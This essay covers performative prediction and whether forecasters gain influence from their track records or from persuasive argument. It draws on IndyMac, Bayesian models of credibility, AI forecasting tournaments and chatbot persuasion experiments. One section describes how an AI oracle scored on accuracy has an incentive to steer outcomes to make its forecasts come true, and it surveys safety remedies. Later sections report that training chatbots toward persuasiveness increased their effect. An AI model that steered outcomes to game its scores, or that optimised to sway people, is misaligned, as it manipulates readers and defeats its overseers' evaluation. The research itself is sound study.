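# Track record and persuasive argument as sources of a forecaster's influence

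## How a forecast can change what it predicts

A performative prediction changes the probability of the event it predicts because people learn of it and act on it. Economists have argued about such predictions for about a century, and machine learning researchers have built a field around them since 2020. Bank failures are the usual example. No ordinary bank keeps enough cash to repay all its depositors at once, so a forecast that a bank will fail can cause it to fail if depositors believe the forecast.

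IndyMac, a $32 billion mortgage lender in California, failed in roughly this way in July 2008. On June 26 Senator Charles Schumer of New York wrote to its regulators that the bank "could face a failure if prescriptive measures are not taken quickly" (Los Angeles Times, *Regulators to Schumer on IndyMac*, 2008). The letter became public, and Jaret Seiberg, a bank analyst, warned at the time that it could itself set off a run (National Mortgage News, *Schumer's IndyMac Queries Raise Eyebrows*). Over the next 11 business days depositors withdrew more than $1.3 billion, and on July 11 the regulator closed the bank. The Office of Thrift Supervision named the run that followed Schumer's letter as the immediate cause (*OTS Closes IndyMac Bank and Transfers Operations to FDIC*, 2008).

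It is unclear whether the letter caused the bank to fail. The Treasury Office of Inspector General concluded in its *Material Loss Review of IndyMac Bank, FSB* (2009) that the $1.55 billion in withdrawals affected the timing of the failure, but that the underlying cause was unsound management. Staff at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation had calculated in March that IndyMac needed $2 billion to $3.5 billion of new investment to survive. John Reich, the director of the Office of Thrift Supervision, conceded that nobody would ever know whether the bank would have failed without the run, according to KPBS's *Senator's Warning May Have Doomed IndyMac* (2008).

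Reich's remark applies to performative predictions generally. The event has one probability before the prediction is published (the base probability) and another afterward, and observers must estimate both from a single outcome. By the inspector general's account, IndyMac's base probability of failure was already high, so the letter could not have raised it much, although it plausibly made the bank fail sooner.

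A forecast is self-fulfilling if it makes the predicted event more likely, and self-defeating if it makes the event less likely. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives hospital examples of both. In the self-fulfilling case, a model gives a patient a high chance of dying, so the doctors withdraw life-saving treatment and the patient dies. In the self-defeating case, a model gives a discharged patient a high chance of coming back, so the staff arrange follow-up care and the patient stays at home. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes an everyday self-defeating forecast, in which a navigation system names the fastest route out of a concert and so many drivers take it that it stops being the fastest.

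Whether a forecast makes an event more or less likely depends on who reads it and what they can do about it. Schumer addressed his warning to regulators, who might have prevented what he predicted by acting on it. But depositors also read it, and all they could do was withdraw their money, which made the predicted outcome more likely. Some forecasts are about things that cannot respond to them, such as the icebergs in a captain's warning, as Levmore (2026) observes in *Capital Markets and Oracles*.

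### Fixed points and accuracy

In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that an economic forecast published with authority and reach would necessarily cause economic activity that changed the outcome, so economic theory and statistics alone could never predict the course of the economy. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts his argument and the 1954 replies by Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani and, separately, by Herbert Simon. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which have no effect on events, from public ones, and asked when a public prediction can still come true after people have reacted to it.

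If the probability that results from publishing a forecast never jumps as the forecast changes, at least one forecast will be accurate even after its publication has affected the outcome. This can be shown on a square graph with the published forecast on the horizontal axis and the resulting probability on the vertical axis, both running from 0 to 1. The curve is unbroken from the left edge of the square to the right edge, so it must meet the diagonal somewhere. At that point, called a fixed point, the forecast equals the true probability of the event once the forecast is published.

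The argument guarantees at least one fixed point. It leaves open whether there are several, and several is the troublesome case. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI forecasts a run on a bank, with readers who decide from the forecast whether to withdraw their money. If the paper publishes q, the probability of a run becomes

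q − 1.5(q − 0.1)(q − 0.6)(q − 0.9),

which equals q itself at 10%, 60% and 90%. Publish 30% and the true probability comes out near 25%. Publish 75% and it comes out near 77%. An editor who kept correcting the forecast to match its own effect would settle at 10% from any starting point below 60%, and at 90% from any starting point above it. The bank and its depositors are the same in both cases, and both forecasts are honest once published.

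The usual measures of accuracy do not separate the two. One such measure is calibration, which is how closely forecast probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives 70% to each of ten events, the forecasts are calibrated if seven happen but not if four do.

The other is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. If seven of ten events forecast at 70% happen, the mean score is 0.21.

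At a fixed point q, the expected Brier score is q(1 − q). For the newspaper, that is 0.09 at 10%, 0.24 at 60% and 0.09 at 90%. A newspaper that reported a 10% risk across many such banks and one that reported 90% would both be calibrated and have equally good records, but nine times as many bank runs would follow the 90% forecasts.

### The influence coefficient

How much a forecast moves its own event is a quantity, and the simplest model of it comes from Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*. Let p be the base probability of the event and q the probability that the forecaster reports. After publication the probability becomes

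φ = αq + (1 − α)p.

Chan calls this drift because the true probability moves from p towards the report. With α = 0, the forecast changes nothing. Values near 1 describe strongly self-fulfilling forecasts. Chan's example is inflation, where people who expect prices to rise buy before their cash loses value, and their buying raises prices.

Chan leaves α as a single number, but splitting it into three quantities helps show where influence comes from. *Reach* is the share of people who see the forecast, among those whose actions affect the outcome. *Weight of advice*, a standard measure in experiments on advice, is how far a reader moves from their first estimate toward the advice, as a share of the distance between the two, so 0 is no movement and 1 is full adoption. *Response* is how far the outcome's probability moves for each one-point change in the average belief of everyone whose actions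 affect the outcome.

Suppose that everyone starts out believing p. A person who sees the forecast moves by weight × (q − p), and a person who does not see it stays put. The average belief of the whole group therefore moves by reach × weight × (q − p), and the probability of the event moves by response times that:

φ = p + reach × weight × response × (q − p).

This can be rearranged into Chan's equation, with α = reach × weight × response. The influence coefficient, α, is how far the outcome's probability moves for each point of difference between it and the forecast.

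Suppose a bank's base probability of failure is 30% and a forecaster announces 80%. Half of the depositors see the announcement (reach 0.5), they move their estimates 40% of the way from 30% to 80% (weight 0.4), and each one-point rise in average belief raises the probability of failure by one point (response 1). Then α = 0.5 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.2. Depositors who saw the forecast now believe 50%, so the average belief is 40%, and the probability of failure also rises to 40%. The forecast is therefore wrong by 40 points, whereas it would have been wrong by 50 if it had never been published.

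That last effect makes it harder to judge forecasters by their records. In the drift model, publication multiplies every error by 1 − α. At α = 0.9, the same 50-point error would have ended as a 5-point one, and the forecaster would have looked excellent. A track record is clear evidence of foresight only where the forecaster had little influence at the time.

Because the three factors multiply, very different forecasters can have the same α. A forecast that 5% of depositors see and believe completely has as much influence as one that half of them see and give a tenth as much weight. If any factor is zero, α is zero, so even a celebrated forecaster of eclipses has no influence on them.

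The assumption that readers start at p is convenient but often false. If they start somewhere else, α still gives the change in the outcome for each extra point in the forecast, but even a perfectly accurate forecast changes the outcome. If the depositors in the example initially believe that failure has a 10% chance when the truth is 30%, a forecaster who publishes exactly 30% raises the average belief by 4 points and the probability of failure to 34%. IndyMac's depositors may well have been in this position. The inspector general found that the regulator had given the bank high ratings until shortly before it failed.

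Response is the least constant of the three. Near a tipping point, a small change in belief can have a large effect, and IndyMac seems to have been near one. The banking consultant Burt Ely told Michigan Public (2008) that the $1.3 billion withdrawn was about 7% of its deposits. A single value of α cannot describe the response near a tipping point. As long as α is below 1, Chan's straight line has only one fixed point, the base probability. The newspaper example has three because its curve steepens in the middle. When the forecast is around 60%, each extra point adds more than a point to the probability of a run, while around 10% it adds less than half a point.

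Response can also be negative, as with the drivers leaving the concert, which makes α negative. Chan's drift model excludes this by keeping α between 0 and 1. He handles one case of negative response with a second model, in which a forecast close to 0 or 1 pulls the probability back towards 50%. He gives the example of an election in which forecasters call one candidate a near-certain winner, so that candidate's supporters stay at home and the race tightens. The decomposition applies there too, but response now changes with the forecast.

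Of Morgenstern's two terms, reach is one factor of α, and authority is at least a large part of another, the weight of advice. He did not say what authority consists of.

### AI systems as oracles

AI researchers came to the problem through a safety proposal. An oracle is an AI system that answers questions and takes no other action in the world, which should make it easier to control than a system that acts. But its answers can still affect the world because people read them. Rubi and Johannes, in a post on the Alignment Forum, argue that developers who evaluate an oracle on its accuracy give it an incentive to make the world more predictable. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways to get a good score, learning and steering. Steering means changing outcomes through the choice of what to forecast, and it does not require intent.

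Rubi and Johannes give the example of a stock-market oracle that investors trust. They buy when it predicts a rise and sell when it predicts a fall, which moves prices in the predicted direction. Either forecast would come true, so accuracy alone does not determine which one the oracle issues. Chan's proofs show that the incentive problem is worse, because scoring rules designed to reward honest reports, including the Brier score, generally stop doing so once α is above zero.

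It is less clear that a trained system would exploit any of this. Rubi and Johannes point out that historical training data contain no examples in which the system's own forecast affected the outcome. Training on these data therefore leaves open whether the system will later predict what would happen without its forecast or take the forecast's effects into account. One remedy is to hide a random share of the forecasts until the questions resolve and to train the system only on those. But operators who want an answer will ask again in different words, and the answer they see then affects the outcome used to score the hidden forecast.

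*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes consequence-invariant training to remove a forecaster's incentive to influence outcomes. According to *AI Safety* (2026), the system can forecast how an action would change the world, but causing that change does not help it meet its training objective. Under this rule, developers also may not choose between saved versions of the system based on the errors each makes after release. Where there are several fixed points, meaning forecasts that would each prove accurate if published, a separate component selects one by explicit, audited criteria. Someone still has to set those criteria, so the choice between forecasting a 10% and a 90% chance of a bank run remains, but it becomes visible.

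All of these measures act on the forecaster, but the influence coefficient α depends on the readers, so a system with no incentive to steer can have the same α as one that tries to. If a laboratory scores an AI system's forecasts and shows them to nobody, reach is zero, and so is α. The experiment is then harmless as long as nobody acts on the forecasts, however persuasive or well regarded the system might be outside the laboratory. Once traders or voters can see the forecasts, the experiment becomes an intervention, and the accuracy scores include its effects.

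Reach depends largely on who publishes the forecast, and response depends largely on the event. The dispute is mostly over the third factor, the weight of advice, and the first question is what determines it. One view is that readers give weight to a forecaster who has been right before. Another is that they give weight to the rationale, the written reasoning that accompanies a forecast. A third is that the weight depends on the forecaster's fame, office and reach. The IndyMac case can't be used to tell which view is right, because Schumer's letter combined a senator's office with a description of the bank's problems.

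The second question is which measurements of AI systems reveal that weight. Forecasting benchmarks score systems on questions whose answers are not yet known. Persuasion evaluations test how far a system's messages or conversations change people's stated beliefs or choices. If readers follow forecasters with good track records, a system's benchmark score should be a fair guide to its influence, provided that readers hear of the score. If they follow the best arguments, persuasion evaluations should be the better guide. If they follow forecasters who are famous or hold high office, neither measurement may be of much use.

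## The case for track record

Most people who read a forecast cannot judge the reasoning behind it, but they can see whether it comes true. When a weather app gives a 70% chance of rain without any reasons, people who couldn't read a pressure chart take an umbrella because the app has usually been right. The strongest version of the track-record view holds that forecasters in general gain influence this way. Once a forecaster has been right often enough, readers give its forecasts a lot of weight even when it offers no argument.

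On this view, past accuracy is the best evidence a layperson has about a forecaster, and laypeople respond to it. Philosophers have mainly defended the first claim. Testing the second requires experiments that show readers a forecaster's past accuracy and measure how much their views change.

### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

The philosopher Alvin Goldman, in *Experts* (2001), asks how a layperson can choose between two experts who contradict each other. The layperson has no opinions about the field good enough to test the experts against. Goldman considers five kinds of evidence the layperson could use instead: the arguments each expert gives, how many other experts agree with each, ratings and credentials, signs of bias, and their track records.

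Arguments help a layperson less than one might expect. Many of their premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning only people in the field can tell whether they are true. A layperson also struggles to judge how strongly the premises support the conclusion, especially when a rival expert disputes that support. But if one expert rebuts every point and the other leaves the rebuttals unanswered, the layperson can infer that the first probably knows more. Goldman accepts this inference but considers it delicate, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are.

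Counting experts has a different weakness, because some of them may add no evidence. Goldman uses Bayes' rule to prove that a disciple who repeats whatever a guru believes, true or false, adds none. Extra experts count only if they would sometimes have caught the first one's mistakes. Ratings and credentials have the same problem, since they indirectly reflect other experts' agreement. Bias is easier for an outsider to spot. Goldman cites a study of research on cancer drugs in which 38% of the nonprofit-funded reports reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. But evidence of bias mostly helps a layperson decide whom to discount, and it is little use when both experts have something to gain.

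Goldman writes that track records "may provide the novice's best source of evidence". He argues that novices can judge an expert's past claims even if they can't judge the expert's present ones, because a claim that only specialists can check at one time may be open to everyone later. In 2000, only specialists could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but on that day anyone in Santa Fe can check by looking up. Someone who repeatedly predicts such outcomes correctly must know something that others don't, and the others can work this out without learning any astronomy.

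This argument suits forecasting unusually well because a forecast with a date and a clear test can always be checked eventually, whereas a claim about the causes of a past war may never be. Goldman also notes that a lucky guess is unlikely when a question has thousands of possible answers, as when a doctor picks a medicine. Many forecasts answer yes-or-no questions, where lucky guesses are common, so a forecaster needs a longer record to rule out luck as convincingly.

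He does not claim that laypeople usually have this evidence. A juror, for example, cannot leave the courtroom to research how often each expert witness has been right. His conclusion is about what would justify trusting a forecaster, and people can trust one for much worse reasons.

### How quickly a record builds credibility

Suppose that one forecaster in five is skilled, and that skilled forecasters answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly while ordinary ones answer 60% correctly. A newcomer gets eight of the first ten right. Among 100 newcomers, about six of the 20 skilled ones and about ten of the 80 ordinary ones would score exactly eight. The chance that this newcomer is skilled is therefore about six in 16, or 38%.

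Bayes' rule gives the same answer for a record of any length. The odds of skill start at 20 to 80, or 1/4. Each hit multiplies them by 0.8/0.6 = 4/3, and each miss multiplies them by 0.2/0.4 = 1/2. After h hits and m misses,

odds of skill = (1/4) × (4/3)^h × (1/2)^m.

Eight hits and two misses give odds of 0.62, or a probability of 38%. Forty hits and ten misses give odds of about 24, or a probability of 96%. The forecaster was right 80% of the time in both cases, but the longer record is far stronger evidence.

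These figures determine the reader's weight of advice. For example, a reader might think an event has a 50% chance and then hear the forecaster say yes. If the forecaster is equally reliable on events that happen and events that don't, the reader's probability for the event should now equal their probability that the forecaster is right. That probability is 64% for an unknown forecaster, 68% after ten questions and 79% after fifty. If a yes counts as a forecast of 100%, the weight of advice rises from 0.28 to 0.35 and then to 0.58, so fifty questions roughly double the forecaster's influence if reach and response stay the same. No record could raise the weight above 0.6 in this example, because even a skilled forecaster is wrong one time in five.

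One miss cancels between two and three hits. Misses also hurt newcomers more. A miss takes a forecaster at 38% down to 24%, but one at 96% drops only to 92%, so an established forecaster can miss occasionally without losing much reputation.

A track record takes longer to distinguish forecasters when their accuracy is similar. If ordinary forecasters were right 75% of the time instead of 60%, a skilled one would typically need about 650 questions to reach the 96% that took fifty questions before. It also takes longer when the events are rare. If one forecaster gives each of a series of unrelated events a 1% chance and another gives each 5%, seventeen of them must fail to happen before the evidence favors the first forecaster by even two to one.

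The number of years it takes to tell skill from luck depends on how often the questions resolve. Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, compared skilled forecasters with a pundit who flips a coin. A forecaster who picks the winner 75% of the time would need 24 elections, or 96 years, to have a 95% chance of being ahead of the pundit. The forecasting site FiveThirtyEight had that hit rate, having called three of the previous four elections correctly. Counting results from individual states helps less than it might seem, because a forecaster who is wrong about one state tends to be wrong about others in the same year. By the paper's formula, if the correlation between errors in different states is 0.2, 51 contests are worth about as much as five independent ones.

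AI systems can answer forecasting questions much faster than presidential elections occur. The forecasting website Metaculus scored 173 AI systems on 297 questions that resolved between January and May 2026. That is more than enough questions to distinguish a forecaster who is right 80% of the time from one who is right 60% of the time, provided the questions are reasonably independent.

Reputations can also grow faster than the evidence for them. Nate Silver, who founded FiveThirtyEight, is the best-known election forecaster in the United States. In an article carried by The Independent (Uganda), Grimmer credits Silver's accurate predictions in 2008 and 2012 with bringing election forecasts into the political mainstream. In the model above, two correct calls raise the probability that a forecaster is skilled from 20% to only 31%. Silver's rise is good evidence that a visible record brings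 influence, but much weaker evidence that readers can tell a long record from a short one.

The calculation also assumes that readers see the whole record. An ordinary forecaster who gets 30 of 50 questions right and drops 13 of the misses can advertise an accuracy of 81% (30 of 37) instead of 60%, so it matters who keeps the score. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), a public archive from a group that surveys political scientists about American democracy, leaves resolved and annulled questions on display so that the record stays complete.

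Easy questions can similarly make a forecaster look more skilled than they are. In a 2022 tournament on existential risks (threats to humanity's survival), simple algorithms did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that then didn't happen, according to *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. A hit rate therefore means little until readers compare it with others' scores on the same questions.

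Even a complete record on identical questions can mislead a community that relies on it too soon. In *Track Records*, Huang simulated scientists who estimated how often a coin lands heads by tossing it themselves. Each could see how accurate everyone's past predictions had been. When they also adopted the views of those with the best records, the group became less accurate than when they all worked alone. The early rankings came from luck, and as everyone's views moved toward those of the lucky few, their opinions soon became too similar for the records to distinguish good scientists from bad ones. The group was much more accurate when it ignored the rankings for the first fifty tosses.

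Huang's scientists choose whom to follow by rank, however short the records are. Most people would see an AI forecaster's record on a leaderboard, and a reader who glances at one probably wouldn't discount an early lead the way someone who did the Bayesian calculation would.

### A branded AI forecaster

If accuracy brings influence, superforecasters should have a lot of it, since they are selected for unusually high accuracy in forecasting tournaments and have been around for years. Yet *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* argues that close to $100 million from effective altruist donors has produced few tangible gains.

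Scott Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) explains superforecasters' limited influence in a way that is consistent with the track-record view. Superforecasters are expensive and slow to consult, and hardly anyone has heard of them. A client who wants to rely on their answer first has to persuade colleagues that superforecasters exist and forecast well. Silver is widely known as a good forecaster, but he can't answer everyone's questions. An AI forecaster could be as well known as Silver and available to everybody. Alexander paid $8 for a forecast from one, FutureSearch, and got it in five minutes. If a product like this earned Silver's reputation, people could cite its forecasts and expect others to know how reliable they were.

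A track record can also be easier to grasp as trading profits than as a Brier score, since few readers could say whether a score of 0.15 is impressive. The founder of one startup told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a market where people bet on events.

Two of Alexander's other reasons are unrelated to accuracy. He expects people to accept an oddly precise figure such as 11% from a machine, though they would scoff at it from a person, because science fiction has taught them that machines think this way. He also points out that an AI forecaster isn't after the reader's money, as traders in a prediction market are. Goldman would count that as evidence about interests and biases. If AI forecasters become influential, it will be hard to tell how much of their influence comes from their track records.

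There are already signs of what Alexander describes. Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) presented forecasts from three AI systems alongside those of political scientists and introduced each system by its tournament results. Preseen, for instance, had placed third among more than 1,200 human and AI entrants in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup. The political scientists had a record of excessive pessimism, so Bright Line Watch adjusted their forecasts to match how often such events had actually happened, which did not require finding fault with anyone's reasoning.

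Good track records could not settle disagreements between the AI systems, though. Asked whether any state would lose its law against lawsuits meant to silence critics, Mantic gave a probability of 5%, FutureSearch 61% and Preseen 98%. All three were in the top eight of that summer's Metaculus Cup. A layperson who consulted them would again face Goldman's problem of choosing between experts who contradict each other, with nearly equal track records to compare.

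The disagreement was about whether a past event met the question's terms, and Bright Line Watch decided such cases by looking at the evidence. Preseen and FutureSearch were almost certain that a senior military officer had joined an election campaign, citing a former vice admiral who had filed to run for Congress. Metaculus resolved the question as yes. On the lawsuit question, Bright Line Watch found the evidence insufficient and did not recommend resolving it, despite Preseen's 98% forecast. The track-record view is about readers who can't check a forecaster's reasons. When readers can check them, a high ranking may lead them to consider the forecast but have little further influence.

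### The treaty forecasts

Alexander also describes rejecting the forecasts of two AI systems despite their track records. He asked FutureSearch and Preseen how likely the United States and China were to sign a treaty to slow down AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centers. FutureSearch gave 1% and Preseen gave 2.2%. Alexander belongs to a movement that has spent much of its money and energy trying to bring about such a treaty. He was briefly alarmed, then decided that the question was not the kind these systems are good at. He admits that this looks bad in an essay predicting that other people will be too stubborn to trust them: "I still reject them the first time they really challenge my worldview".

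This is one reader's account of himself, and it doesn't give his probabilities before and after he saw the forecasts, so nobody can calculate his weight of advice. He may have given the forecasts some weight and still supported the treaty, since a 2% chance of something very valuable can be worth pursuing. But he says he rejected them, and few readers would be more sympathetic to an AI forecaster. He had just argued that it would be foolish to doubt superforecasters on the short-range questions that tournaments test.

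His reaction also matters for the outcome. If the treaty's supporters believed the 1% forecast and gave up, the treaty would become less likely, making the forecast partly self-fulfilling. The people best placed to affect the event also have the strongest reasons to reject the forecast. An AI system could have high credibility with the general public and very little with the few hundred people whose decisions affect the outcome.

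Alexander defends the rejection by saying that AI experts, including many safety advocates, have beaten superforecasters at predicting the course of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* only partly supports this. On 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall, and both groups underestimated AI progress. The experts included specialists in climate, nuclear war and pandemics, so the result doesn't show whether safety advocates in particular did better. In any case, underestimating the technology is a different mistake from misjudging whether two governments will sign a treaty, which is the kind of short-range geopolitical question superforecasters practice on most.

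### Successor models and long-range questions

Alexander raised a fair question about how well a forecaster's record on some questions predicts their accuracy on others. AI forecasters face a version of this problem that Silver didn't, because developers keep replacing the models that earned the record with new ones.

Goldman argues that reputation can pass from teacher to pupil, because people trained by proven experts probably have similar knowledge and methods. An AI forecaster usually consists of a general-purpose model and a scaffold, the software that takes the model through its research step by step. When a company installs a newer model, the scaffold can stay. *AI forecasting in 2026* estimates that a good scaffold is worth about nine months of progress in the underlying models, so the new system can keep much of what distinguished the old one. The underlying models have also been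 improving steadily, so it is reasonable to expect a successor to be at least as good on average.

A reader could be less sure than that and still save a lot of time. Suppose they are 96% confident that the old system was skilled. They think there is an even chance that its successor is as skilled as the old one, and otherwise they treat it as a newcomer with a 20% chance of skill. Their confidence in the successor is then 0.5 × 96% + 0.5 × 20% = 58%. A newcomer with typical skilled results would need about 19 questions to reach the same level. The weight of advice on a yes-or-no question falls from 0.58 to 0.43, still well above the 0.28 for an unknown forecaster.

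In practice the old record is less certain than 96%, because the Metaculus Cup has only about fifty questions a season and its leading entrants are much closer together than 80% and 60%. Preseen's system came third in the spring, was 40th when Alexander wrote about the summer contest in July, and was listed as eighth by Bright Line Watch by August 19. Rankings this unstable are weak evidence of which leading system is best. Separating two forecasters who differ by five percentage points would take some 650 questions, more than two tournaments as large as Metaculus's spring series would provide. By the time the results were in, both companies might well have changed their models, and readers may go on trusting the brand without noticing that the system behind it is new.

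Applying a track record to a different type of question is riskier than applying it to a newer model. Grimmer and colleagues warn that success in forecasting sports or congressional races may not carry over even to presidential elections. Hardly any record exists for forecasts of events decades away. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* found old forecasts too vague to score, such as a 1964 prediction that a central data store "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. That prediction could have come true in any of several decades, depending on whether "wide access" means thousands of people or billions.

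In the existential-risk tournament, forecasters who were accurate at short range did not tend to agree about the distant future, which makes short-range accuracy less useful as a substitute. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports no correlation between participants' accuracy on the short-run questions and their beliefs about existential risk, so a reader who followed the most accurate participants would have had no particular reason to arrive at a high or low estimate of the risk. This doesn't prove that good short-range forecasters are bad at long-range questions, because those questions have yet to resolve.

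*Evaluating expertise* distinguishes black-box assessment of an expert, which uses only past accuracy, from clear-box assessment, which examines how the expert reaches conclusions. The essay argues that clear-box assessment gives a better idea of how far the expertise generalizes. An AI system that predicts elections well because it finds the latest polls quickly will be of little help with a treaty that has no precedent, but one that does well because it is good at working out what governments want might be. Their track records would look the same, so the reader would have to examine their reasoning to tell them apart, which Goldman thought laypeople were badly equipped to do.

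## The case for persuasive argument

Few if any of IndyMac's depositors can have known how often Senator Schumer had been right about banks. This is usual, because most of what people hear about the future comes from journalists, politicians, colleagues and chatbots, and hardly anyone tracks how accurate they are. Even forecasters with good records often have none on the question at hand, as with the treaty to slow down AI, and a reader who waited for one would get it too late to use. People mostly have to decide based on a claim and some reasons for it.

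The argument view holds that forecasters persuade people mostly through the reasons they give. An argument tells readers what a forecaster knows, whereas a track record shows only that the forecaster probably knows something. A depositor who hears that regulators have just refused the bank an emergency loan learns something about the bank's chances, and if the claim is true, it hardly matters who made it. Arguments also work immediately, whereas a newcomer may need dozens of resolved questions before their track record has much influence. Goldman doubted that laypeople can judge experts' arguments, but this is a reason why arguments *shouldn't* sway laypeople, while the argument view concerns whether they do.

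Experiments with chatbots are an unusually good test of whether arguments can persuade without a track record. Participants typically know nothing about the system they talk to and have never seen it proved right or wrong on the subject, so its track record can't explain any change in their views.

### How a persuasion evaluation works

Researchers ask each participant to rate their agreement with a statement, usually on a scale from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigns participants to a persuasive conversation or to a control group, whose members either chat about something neutral or have no conversation. Everyone then rates the statement again. The effect is the difference between the two groups' average second ratings, so if the persuasion group averages 60 and the control group averages 50, the conversation moved people by 10 points.

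The control group is needed because people's answers drift when researchers ask them the same question twice. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so the conversation should be the only systematic difference between them. The first rating mainly makes the estimate more precise, since researchers can adjust for each person's initial answer.

Some participants may also guess what the researchers want to hear and say it. A follow-up weeks or months later reduces this problem, because people are unlikely to keep up a polite answer for that long. It also shows how much of the effect lasts.

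These effects are measured in points, but they can be roughly converted to weight of advice. If the average participant starts at 50 and the chatbot argues for complete agreement (100), a 10-point effect moves the participant a fifth of the way, which is a weight of 0.2.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, published in *Science* in December 2025, reports three experiments with 76,977 participants in total. Some people took part in more than one experiment, so there were 42,357 different people. British adults talked to one of 19 language models in conversations meant to persuade them of a position on one of 707 political issues. The conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes.

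Conversations with a model persuaded people more than a single written message did. A 200-word message from GPT-4o moved readers by 6.1 points, while a conversation with it moved people by about 9. For GPT-4.5, the figures were 6.9 and 10.5.

Larger models were slightly more persuasive, gaining about 1.6 points with each tenfold increase in the computation used to train them. Post-training, the further training that shapes a model's behavior after it has learned from a large body of text, could matter more. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two were thought to be the same size. The researchers estimated that a hundredfold increase in computation would add only 3.2 points.

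The researchers also post-trained models to persuade. They trained a separate reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points to the 7.3-point effect of two open models, one small and one large. In the preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues report that the small one, Llama 3.1 8B, rose from about 6 points to 9, matching the August 2024 GPT-4o. Anyone with modest computing resources could do the same. The gain was only 0.6 points for models that companies had already post-trained heavily. Training the open models to imitate successful conversations barely made them more persuasive.

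The chatbots' persuasiveness also depended on their instructions, which the researchers assigned at random from eight prompts. A prompt that only told the chatbot to be as persuasive as it could shifted people's opinions by 8.3 points. A prompt to supply facts and evidence did best, at 10.6 points. Moral reframing (arguing from the listener's own values) and deep canvassing (drawing out the listener's views before making a case) did worse than the plain instruction, although both have a good reputation among campaigners. Personalization, which many people fear most, added less than half a point on average, even when the chatbot had the participant's age, politics and stated reasons.

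Hackenburg and colleagues attribute much of this to information density, the number of checkable claims in a conversation. Each additional claim was associated with a gain of 0.3 points, and density accounted for 44% of the differences in effect between all the conditions they tested. The correlation between density and persuasion across prompts was 0.77, but its 95% interval was wide, from 0.09 to 0.99. The researchers also randomized the prompts, not the number of claims, so prompts that produced more claims may have increased persuasion in other ways too.

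Between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training had an immediate effect of 15.9 points, and 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed.

In an earlier experiment, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 24 language models write 720 messages on ten American issues and showed them to 25,982 people. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* reports that the leading models were only slightly more persuasive than models a tenth of their size or smaller. After adjusting for whether a message was coherent and on topic, the researchers could no longer detect any advantage of size. The best models already wrote coherent messages every time, so making them bigger could not improve their coherence much.

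### Against advertisements, debaters and fundraisers

An effect of 10 points is hard to judge without knowing how persuasive people are. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared chatbots with real campaign advertisements in two experiments with a total of 19,145 participants. It measured the share of people who ended up on the persuader's side, so its figures aren't comparable with those above. On whether illegal immigrants should pay in-state college tuition rates, a video advertisement raised that share by 13.5 percentage points and the chatbots raised it by 20.3. On the minimum wage, the chatbots raised it by 13.6 points, compared with 5.9 for the advertisement, but the advertisement failed to display, so its figure is an adjusted estimate from a previous study.

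The comparison somewhat favors the chatbots, because the advertisements lasted 30 to 60 seconds, while the typical chatbot wrote more than 600 words over seven turns. A campaign can also show a short video to millions of people who would never agree to a debate.

The second experiment, in November 2025, had four of the newest models at the time argue against each participant's existing opinion. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved 18.7% of people to the other side, GPT-5 15.6%, Gemini 3 14.7% and Grok 4 11.8%. The models ranked in the same order on both issues, though the margins of error on the combined figures are wide.

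Chen and colleagues found no general benefit from facts. When they reused the information prompt from the *Science* experiments, it seemed to make Claude and Grok more persuasive but cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11. They also had a model rate 4,790 conversations for ten persuasion strategies. The prominence of sources and numbers had no detectable relationship with how far people moved, while calls to action, such as urging the participant to phone a representative, had the strongest relationship. These are only correlations, and a chatbot may well suggest a phone call once someone is already coming round.

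The evidence that volume matters has since become stronger. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader in text chats. Random members of the public moved people by 4.7 points, winners of a persuasion tournament by 7.2, and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, by 8.3. AI beat the debaters by 4.6 points, even though they had chosen the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

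The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practice against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. This coaching reduced the AI's lead but didn't eliminate it. Debaters took a minute and a half to write a reply of about 54 words, whereas the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

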